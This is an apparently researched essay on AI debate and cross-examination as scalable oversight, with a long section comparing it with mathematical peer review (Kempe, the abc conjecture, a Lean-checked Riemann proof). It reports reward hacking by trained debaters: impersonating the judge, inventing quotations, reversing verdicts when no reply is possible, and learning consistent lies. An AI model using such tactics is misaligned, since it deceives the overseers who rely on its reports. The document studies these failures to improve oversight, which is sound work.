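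In a mild example from Anthropic's 2023 work, the debater learned to begin arguments for wrong answers by conceding that the right answer might look correct "at first glance". This stopped being a problem when Anthropic trained the judge alongside the debater, using questions with known answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that never saw the arguments stayed at about 67%.

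In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama models to debate. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only method they tested in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters improved. The researchers assigned the debaters their answers, so the experiments could not show whether training makes a model choose better answers itself.

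Kenton and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both the proposer, Alice, and the critic, Bob. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It judged each debate eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

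Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob, her accuracy rose more slowly but did not collapse. Her best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the software rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is only two percentage points, but the stability is valuable because, on real tasks without known answers, nobody would know when to stop training.

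In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first response after training. Bob may lie as long as his attacks improve her solutions. To be useful here, cross-examination has to improve the answer Alice gives before anyone questions her, not just make the debates more honest.

Bob lied, especially to a judge that the researchers had weakened by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. He routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, even though the judge could read the solution itself. A judge like this would also believe an invented quotation from one of Alice's copies, so the overseer would need software to insert the copies' answers into the debate, much as the reading-comprehension experiments used software to mark genuine quotations.

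Letting Alice reply to Bob made the weakened judge harder to fool, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. The extra turn did not help the normal judge. Bob won almost every debate when he could write as much as he liked, so the researchers limited his critiques to between 50 and 150 words. An opponent that could quote unlimited answers from copies might overwhelm the judge in the same way.

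### A critic that agreed and then objected

A training study published in July 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, shows what can happen when a debater contradicts itself openly. Two copies of Qwen3-30B debated difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, before a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The longer version of the debate had four turns:

1. The proposer gives a solution.
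2. The critic comments on it.
3. The proposer replies.
4. The critic gives a final response.

The researchers compared this with a shorter debate that ended after the critic's first comment, with training on the judge's approval alone, and with training on the correct answers. Proposals became more accurate in all four conditions. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate did better than training on the judge's approval alone and worse than training on the correct answers. When the judge was another copy of Qwen3-30B, the four conditions produced similar results, probably because that judge could already recognise nearly all correct solutions. These results come from one run per condition, and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into those for the comparison without a critic.

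After the first 50 steps of training on the longer debate, the judge's agreement with the true answers dropped sharply, mostly because it was rejecting correct proposals. The critic had learned to call every proposal inadequate in strong language. It had also learned to say in its first comment that a proposal appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The stronger judge also rejected more correct proposals as training went on, but the change was slower and smaller.

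The proposer could still learn to be right even when the judge rejected almost everything, because the training software ran eight debates on each problem and rewarded each proposal relative to the average of the eight. Suppose four proposals are right and four are wrong, and the judge accepts right ones 10% of the time and wrong ones 2% of the time. The average acceptance rate is 6%, so training favors right proposals, which score 4 percentage points above the average, over wrong ones, which score 4 points below it.

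The critic had already contradicted itself in the transcript, and the Llama judge had read and disregarded its statements that the proposal looked correct. Questioning an earlier copy of the critic would have produced more such statements, but exposing a contradiction helps only if the judge gives it weight.

The overseer could take this decision away from the judge, for example by having software deduct part of the critic's reward whenever the critic reverses its verdict. It could also make the critic choose a position before speaking, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* does. Either rule would discourage late reversals, but neither would penalise a critic that attacked every proposal from the beginning. The researchers attribute both tactics to the fact that the critic is rewarded only for getting the proposal rejected and has the last word. They suggest penalising the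 critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

### What longer debates add

In July 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for the effects of training without changing the models' weights. It used best-of-N, which generates many arguments and selects those the judge rates highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique, for a total of more than 52,000 texts. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if either debater picked its best argument out of, say, ten.

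On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge preferred raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique reversed the loss of accuracy, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. Replies also helped on visual logic puzzles. On formal mathematical proofs, a critique reduced reward hacking, but a reply made the selected solutions more likely to win and less accurate. A longer debate is therefore often harder to exploit, but it can give the proposer another chance to persuade the judge of something false.

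The main results cover only 28 questions. On programming and logic, debate with the extra turns did better than a proposer given the same amount of extra text for its own reasoning, so the gain did not come merely from adding text. On formal proofs, extra reasoning worked better than debate.

Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the strongest critiques gave no clear improvement over using ordinary ones. But in preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics were no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its own method may put too little pressure on the proposer for a stronger critic to matter. The amount of pressure would also affect cross-examination, because questions from an untrained opponent might expose inexperienced liars but fail once the proposer had learned to expect them.

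The same experiment shows how a judge can give contradictions too much weight. To save money, the researchers turned off Sonnet's private reasoning, so the critic had to look for errors while writing to the judge. It often claimed to find several flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one, and by then the judge might no longer believe it. An overseer who penalises every change of mind would teach debaters to defend their mistakes.

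### What cross-examination would reward

Suppose an overseer trains debaters under a rule that a debater loses if its isolated copies contradict it. This rule rewards consistency, but it rewards truth only if false answers are harder to keep consistent than true ones.

Suppose that without cross-examination, wrong answers win 60% of their debates and right answers win 55% of theirs, because a liar can choose whatever the judge finds most persuasive. Training would then favour lying. If cross-examination catches 20% of wrong answers and, because honest debaters sometimes slip, 2% of right ones, the win rates become 48% and 54%, and training favours honesty. But if liars learn to avoid contradictions until cross-examination catches only 5% of wrong answers, those answers win 57% of the time and training favours lying again. In this example, training favours lying whenever cross-examination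 catches less than about 10% of wrong answers.

The argument for cross-examination is that a lying debater has to keep its answers consistent across every question an opponent might ask. Suppose a debater claims that 70 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. The true count is 60, and the debater has counted the multiples of ten twice. The opponent asks a copy of the debater how many are divisible by neither. A copy that works it out says 40, which contradicts the claim because 70 and 40 add up to 110. A more careful copy subtracts 70 from 100 and says 30. The opponent then asks how many numbers in each group of ten are divisible by 2 or 5. To reach 70, the copies have to claim that at least one group contains seven, and the judge can count the numbers in that group and find only six. An honest debater's copies don't have to plan for such questions, because correct calculations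 agree with each other.

A model could learn to anticipate these questions, but there are far more of them than it can encounter in training. If each new question is likely to catch a liar, solving the problem correctly may be easier to learn than maintaining a false answer. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training made her ignore the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. They suggest that solving the problems was the easier way to win. They did not question copies, and they describe an instruction to mislead as a mild test compared with learned misbehaviour.

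The counterargument is that a capable model can easily keep to a fixed false story. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a drug trial assigned patients to treatments at random. If the opponent asks how, every copy can say that a computer generated the list, because that is how such trials usually work. If asked who kept the list, every copy can say that an independent statistician did. The judge cannot check these answers by calculating or counting anything, and only the trial's records would show that they are false.

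Training would make such stories more consistent, because whenever a copy lost a debate by giving an unusual detail, the update would make all future copies less likely to give it. Debaters could also learn to choose lies with few checkable consequences, or to answer so vaguely that their answers never conflict. These habits would reduce contradictions without making the debaters more honest.

The questioner may also misbehave. An opponent rewarded for winning would exploit honest mistakes as readily as lies, much as Bob invented errors in correct solutions.

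Barnes and colleagues also feared that training on this kind of game might never become stable. Kenton and colleagues checked for this in their own training by matching Alice against earlier and later versions of Bob. They found no clear cycles, but questioning copies could still introduce them.

Even a well-designed reward may not teach what its designers intend, as Guan and Hou found with prover-estimator debate. Reasoning about incentives alone can't show which of these arguments is right.

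### The experiment that would decide

Researchers could train the same model, with the same judge and problems, under three conditions:

- **No questions:** the debaters argue as usual.
- **Ordinary questions:** the opponent may question the debater, which sees the whole debate when it answers.
- **Isolated copies:** the opponent may ask the same number of questions, but isolated copies, rewound to before the opponent's objection, answer them.

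Comparing the last two conditions would isolate the effect of rewinding and separation. Without the ordinary questions for comparison, researchers could not rule out that an improvement came from giving the judge more to read. The judge should see every answer from the copies.

The most important measure is how often the proposer's first answer is right on new problems, since the developer keeps that part. Researchers should also track how often copies contradict right and wrong answers as training continues, using types of question the debaters never saw in training. If copies rarely contradict wrong answers any more but wrong answers are still common, the model has learned to lie consistently. If wrong answers become rarer than in the condition with ordinary questions, and stay rarer, training with cross-examination has favoured true answers.

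If questioning raised accuracy from 75% to 77%, about the size of the gain from adding Bob, the experiment would need roughly 7,000 test problems in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Using the same problems in every condition would reduce that number. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so each condition needs several runs. The July 2026 study with Qwen3-30B estimated that a 100-step run costs about $250. At that price, five runs in each of the three conditions would cost about $3,750, plus the cost of questioning the copies.

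Mathematics suits cross-examination because a false answer often conflicts with something the judge can calculate. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment on claims more like the one about the drug trial, where a liar can rely on familiar details. They could use long documents that neither the judge nor the copies can see during questioning, then check the answers against the text. They could also start some runs with a model already trained to tell one consistent false story, to see whether questioning removes the story or only improves it.

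## Whether questioning can replace time and many independent checkers

Even if training with cross-examination stopped debaters from lying, they would still make honest mistakes, and the judge would still have to decide how far to trust an argument in which nobody had found a fault. Courts and journals leave such arguments open to later correction, but the delay helps only because of what happens in the meantime. Someone tries again to find the flaw, or invents a concept or tool that exposes it. Real-world results come in, such as a bridge cracking. People who think differently read the argument, as do people who gain nothing if it is right.

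The three ways of questioning a model supply these things very unevenly:

| What time and community supply | Rewinding | Isolated copies | Changed contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts to find the flaw | Nothing | Part: many attempts with the same blind spots | Part: copies can search in different ways |
| New concepts and tools | Nothing | Nothing, unless the copies do new research | Nothing, unless someone already has the concept |
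| Results in the world | Nothing new, though a rewound copy can still make a prediction once the result is known | Nothing | Nothing |
| People who think differently | Nothing | Nothing | A small part |
| People with no stake | Part: a copy from before the debater had a side | Nothing | A large part |

Human institutions also do less checking than this list suggests. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. No mathematician can verify every result they need, so they rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A theorem cited by a thousand people may have had only a few careful readers.

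### Kempe's two colour swaps

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. It was accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error in it.

Kempe's method removes one country with at most five neighbours, colours the rest of the map, and then puts the country back. Colouring that country is easy unless its neighbours already use all four colours. In that case, Kempe changes a neighbour's colour by swapping two colours along a chain. To turn a blue neighbour yellow, he swaps blue and yellow in that neighbour and in every blue or yellow country he can reach from it through blue and yellow countries alone. The colouring remains valid after the swap.

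In the hardest case, the country has five neighbours and two of them are blue. Kempe wanted to recolour both, which would leave blue free for the country in the middle.

| | First neighbour | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Blue | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
| After both swaps | Green | Red | Yellow | Green | Yellow |

The first neighbour needs a blue-green swap, which must not reach the fourth neighbour and turn it blue. Kempe showed that it can't if a chain of red and yellow countries joins the second neighbour to the fifth, because the chain walls off the first from the fourth. If there is no such chain, a single red-yellow swap frees red and solves the problem. By the same reasoning, a chain of red and green countries keeps the third neighbour's blue-yellow swap from reaching the fifth neighbour.

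Each swap is safe by itself, but Kempe needed both. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) explains how they can interfere. A green country in the first chain may border a yellow country in the second. The swaps turn both countries blue, so two neighbours end up the same colour. In 1921, Alfred Errera found a map with 17 countries and 45 shared borders on which Kempe's method fails in this way.

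Heawood's example was also a map on which the method failed. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out that four colours were enough for this map, so it was not a counterexample to the theorem. Heawood used the part of Kempe's argument that still held to prove that five colours are always enough.

Suppose someone could have copied Kempe in 1879, rewound the copy to the line about the two swaps, and asked whether he could make both. He would have said yes, and a hundred isolated copies would have agreed, because he believed it. Changing the context is more promising. A copy told that the proof was wrong and asked to draw a map on which it failed might have found one with pencil and paper. But the instruction would have worked by making him do something new, since he had no hidden doubt to reveal.

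Waiting for a real map that needed five colours would never have exposed the error, because the theorem is true. According to *A renewal approach to prove the Four Color Theorem unplugged, Part I* (2023), the first correct proof came in June 1976 and relied on a computer to rule out a smallest counterexample. One critic with a good example was enough to find the flaw, but repairing the proof took almost a century and required a new tool. Kempe's case would also mislead an overseer who scored debaters only on their final answers, because someone defending his flawed proof would still have given the right answer about maps.

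### Five hundred searches

Few people may have looked for an error during those eleven years, but an overseer can start hundreds of searches at once. If 500 searches are independent and each has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

Copies of a model are not independent in this way, since they can all make the same error. Suppose that in 40% of flawed arguments, no model in the family can find the flaw, and that in the rest, each search has a 1% chance of finding it.

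| Searches | Chance of finding the flaw if searches are independent | Chance if the family is blind to 40% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 38.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 59.6% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 60.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 60.0% |

The blind spot matters most when the searches find nothing. If the judge starts out thinking an argument is equally likely to be flawed or sound, 500 independent failed searches reduce the chance of a flaw to 0.7%. With the blind spot, the chance is still 29%, and more copies can't bring it below 28.6%. The judge can't tell from the failed searches alone whether there is a blind spot. The overseer would need to measure it on arguments with known flaws, and those flaws might be easier to find than the one that matters.

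A second model family can help more than extra copies of the first. Suppose the overseer runs 250 searches with each of two families, and each family can't detect 40% of flaws. If their blind spots are unrelated, the chance of success rises to 80%. If the second family also can't detect 80% of the flaws that the first one misses because of its blind spots, the chance is only 66%.

More searches also produce more false alarms. If each search has a 1% chance of reporting a flaw in a sound argument, 500 searches will produce at least one such report 99.3% of the time. This does little harm when the judge can test the report. A critic of Kempe only has to produce a map, and anyone can carry out the two swaps on it. The AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was similarly easy to check. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*,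 the conjecture had been unresolved for almost 90 years before an Anthropic model produced a formula that disproved it. But when the report is a long argument that only experts can follow, 500 searches may leave the judge with several new disputes.

### Errors that different models share

The benefit of a second family therefore depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that models would not look alike merely because both were accurate. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

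Models from the same developer, or built on the same base architecture, shared more errors. So did accurate models, even when they came from different developers. An overseer who picks the two best models to check each other may therefore get a pair that makes unusually similar mistakes. Some of this similarity may be harmless. Kim and colleagues note that one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than another, and good models may prefer it for that reason.

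*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. This measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option, and corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The researchers then looked at how models judge each other's answers. One judge, Google's Gemma 2 27B, marked about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Judges tended to give models similar to themselves higher marks than those models' accuracy could explain.

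This is a problem for a debate in which the judge and both debaters come from the same model family, since the judge may accept a bad step that it would have made itself. But the 60% figure can't be used directly in the calculation about searches, because two models that choose the same wrong option on a test may still notice different flaws in a proof, especially if they have hours to look. People are not independent either, since mathematicians who learned from the same textbooks share habits. Kempe's readers missed the same flaw he did.

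An overseer can get some variety from a single model by giving its copies different contexts. One copy could look for a small counterexample, another could apply the argument to a case where its conclusion is known to be false, and a third could try to rebuild the proof without reading it. These instructions make the copies search in different places but don't give them knowledge that the model's weights lack.

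### The dispute over the abc conjecture

Kempe's error was easy to demonstrate once someone had found it, but experts have argued since 2018 over whether the claimed proof of the abc conjecture contains an error.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let r be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is 30, slightly less than c. The conjecture says that c is seldom much larger than r. More precisely, for any power greater than 1, such as 1.1, c exceeds r raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

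In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture with his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory. Project LANA (2026), a group of mathematicians trying to check the theory by computer, recounts what followed. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto for several days of discussions with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that the argument had a serious defect between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified the theory by treating distinct objects as the same.

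Like the disagreement about the word "between", this one is about when two things count as the same. Rewinding is the power most likely to have helped. Scholze and Stix could have asked a copy of Mochizuki, taken just after he wrote Theorem 3.11 and before he heard any objection, which objects the corollary identifies and in what sense. His answer would have given both sides a fixed statement to argue about. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that the papers do not clearly explain how two calculations of a certain volume come to be equivalent, so the question would have been useful.

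But the visitors would have had to know enough to ask that question. LANA's members held five intensive meetings between February 2025 and February 2026, and they spent much of that time learning which question to ask. They began with a vague difficulty they called the "wall". By the end, they had reduced it to whether a particular diagram commutes (whether two routes through it give the same result) once the theory's three kinds of permitted vagueness are taken into account. Rewinding the person who answers doesn't teach the questioner what to ask. Copies of a capable opponent might have learned the theory faster than the LANA team did, but that gain would have come from more work rather than from rewinding.

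Questioning isolated copies of Mochizuki could have shown whether he had one settled meaning in mind. If the copies had disagreed about which objects were the same, Scholze and Stix would have had strong evidence that the papers left the point open. But his consistent defence of the theory since then suggests that the copies would have agreed, and their agreement would not have shown whether the corollary follows.

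Copies of each side, given different contexts, could have examined the disputed step without knowing that the abc conjecture depended on it. A copy of Scholze could also have worked through the step without his simplifications, and a copy of Mochizuki could have used them. This might have revealed an effect of pride or reputation. But nobody had assigned these mathematicians their sides. Their convictions came from years of study, and a new prompt would not have removed them. If both sides were sincere, questioning would have found no concealed belief, and the outsiders lacked a written proof of the step that they could follow.

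### How the dispute stands in 2026

The journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021, but this did not settle the matter. *Latest on abc* (2020), a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, quotes Scholze as saying that his judgement had not changed, and notes that Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor.

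In July 2026, the members of Project LANA still had no proof of the disputed step and gave no verdict on the theory. They could not tell whether they had found a real gap or had failed to understand the argument. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that, outside the project, most mathematicians in the field consider the conjecture open and the theory faulty, and that hardly any expert will still comment.

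Mochizuki's proof did receive some of the checking that time allows. nLab's *Mochizuki's proof of abc* reproduces an objection from September 2012, in which Vesselin Dimitrov tested a theorem in the fourth paper by its consequences. Assuming two standard conjectures, he found infinitely many cases that contradicted the theorem. Such a test is the closest pure mathematics comes to an empirical result. An AI debater's copies could also run one, since deriving a consequence and checking it requires no new outside evidence.

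New concepts have not brought agreement either. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, Joshi (2025) argues that Mochizuki's papers give no effective way to exhibit the many distinct structures they need, and that his own, more general theory does. Other mathematicians have criticised attempts to reformulate the theory. After fourteen years, the field has a third position and a much more precise statement of the problem.

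The time required also discouraged people from checking. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians won't study the theory without some confidence that it is correct, and can't gain that confidence without studying it. Mochizuki's critics would give a different cause, but a researcher who spends five years on a doubtful proof does risk having nothing to show for it. Copies of a model have no careers to protect, so an overseer can assign a thousand of them to an unpopular argument and, if they find nothing, assign a thousand more.

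### Experts without a side

People who understand a specialised argument often have a stake in it, because they learned it from its author or have built their own work on it. LANA faced this problem when choosing its members. It wanted some independence from Mochizuki but also needed someone who understood his theory deeply, so it recruited Hoshi, who had taken part alongside him in the 2018 discussions. Another of its five core members, Kiran Kedlaya, had spent years trying to verify the proof and said in 2020 that opinion had hardly changed since 2018.

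An overseer can avoid some of this trade-off by questioning a copy of a debater that has never been assigned a side. The copy knows as much as the debater does and has no debate to win. A court's closest equivalent is a judge-appointed expert, who still has a reputation and colleagues to consider.

However, removing the assigned side from a model's context removes only the stake that the context created. If training has rewarded a model for sounding confident, or for approving work like its own, every copy will keep that tendency. Goel and colleagues measured favouritism in judges that nobody had told to favour anyone. Models built by one company may also share an interest that no prompt mentions, for instance if their training has taught them to play down faults in the company's products.

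### Years of checking in a few days

The case for replacing time with questioning is strongest where the institution mainly lacks labour. Five hundred copies working eight hours each do 4,000 hours of work, about two years of full-time work for one person. They don't tire, and an overseer can assign each one a different step. An overseer can also test for concealment more directly than any court can, by asking a debater about its words before it knows the objection, comparing copies that cannot have conferred, and removing its reason to lie. If most lasting errors survive because nobody has looked hard enough, or because someone is hiding them, a few days of such questioning might replace years of ordinary review.

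Recent work in mathematics shows that AI can greatly reduce the labour of preparing a proof for checking. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that a group of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic had expected the work to take years, but the agents finished in 11 days, after several failed attempts and with only occasional guidance from people.

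On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that it is far too long for any person to check. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it.

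The groups reached this verdict by checking the proof with software, not by questioning Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran it through several checking programs, written separately in different programming languages so that a bug in one would be unlikely to appear in another. Mathematicians have proved that two of these programs cannot accept an incorrect argument. The programs provided a second opinion with different weaknesses, which copies of a model can't provide. People still had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann Hypothesis and not an easier claim, which they did by comparing it with a definition already in the library.

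Even here, machines replaced only part of what a community does. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that on 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The wait gives mathematicians time to learn which ideas in the proof are new and what else they can do with them. A month before the announcement, Scholze said that AI had solved problems but had not developed a new theory, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026). He added that mathematicians had found errors when they checked its work.

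Formal checking is also impossible for most questions an overseer might ask debaters. No program can confirm from a text alone that a warehouse roof is steep enough to shed snow or that a drug trial assigned its patients at random. Somebody has to measure the roof or read the trial's records, and questioning copies of the debater cannot replace that.

In the abc dispute, Mochizuki's group has written Lean code for the disputed corollary, but Project LANA reports that it still contains many "black boxes", parts that nobody has filled in yet. A checker that accepted this code would confirm only that the corollary follows if the black boxes do what Mochizuki says they do, and his critics doubt that they do.
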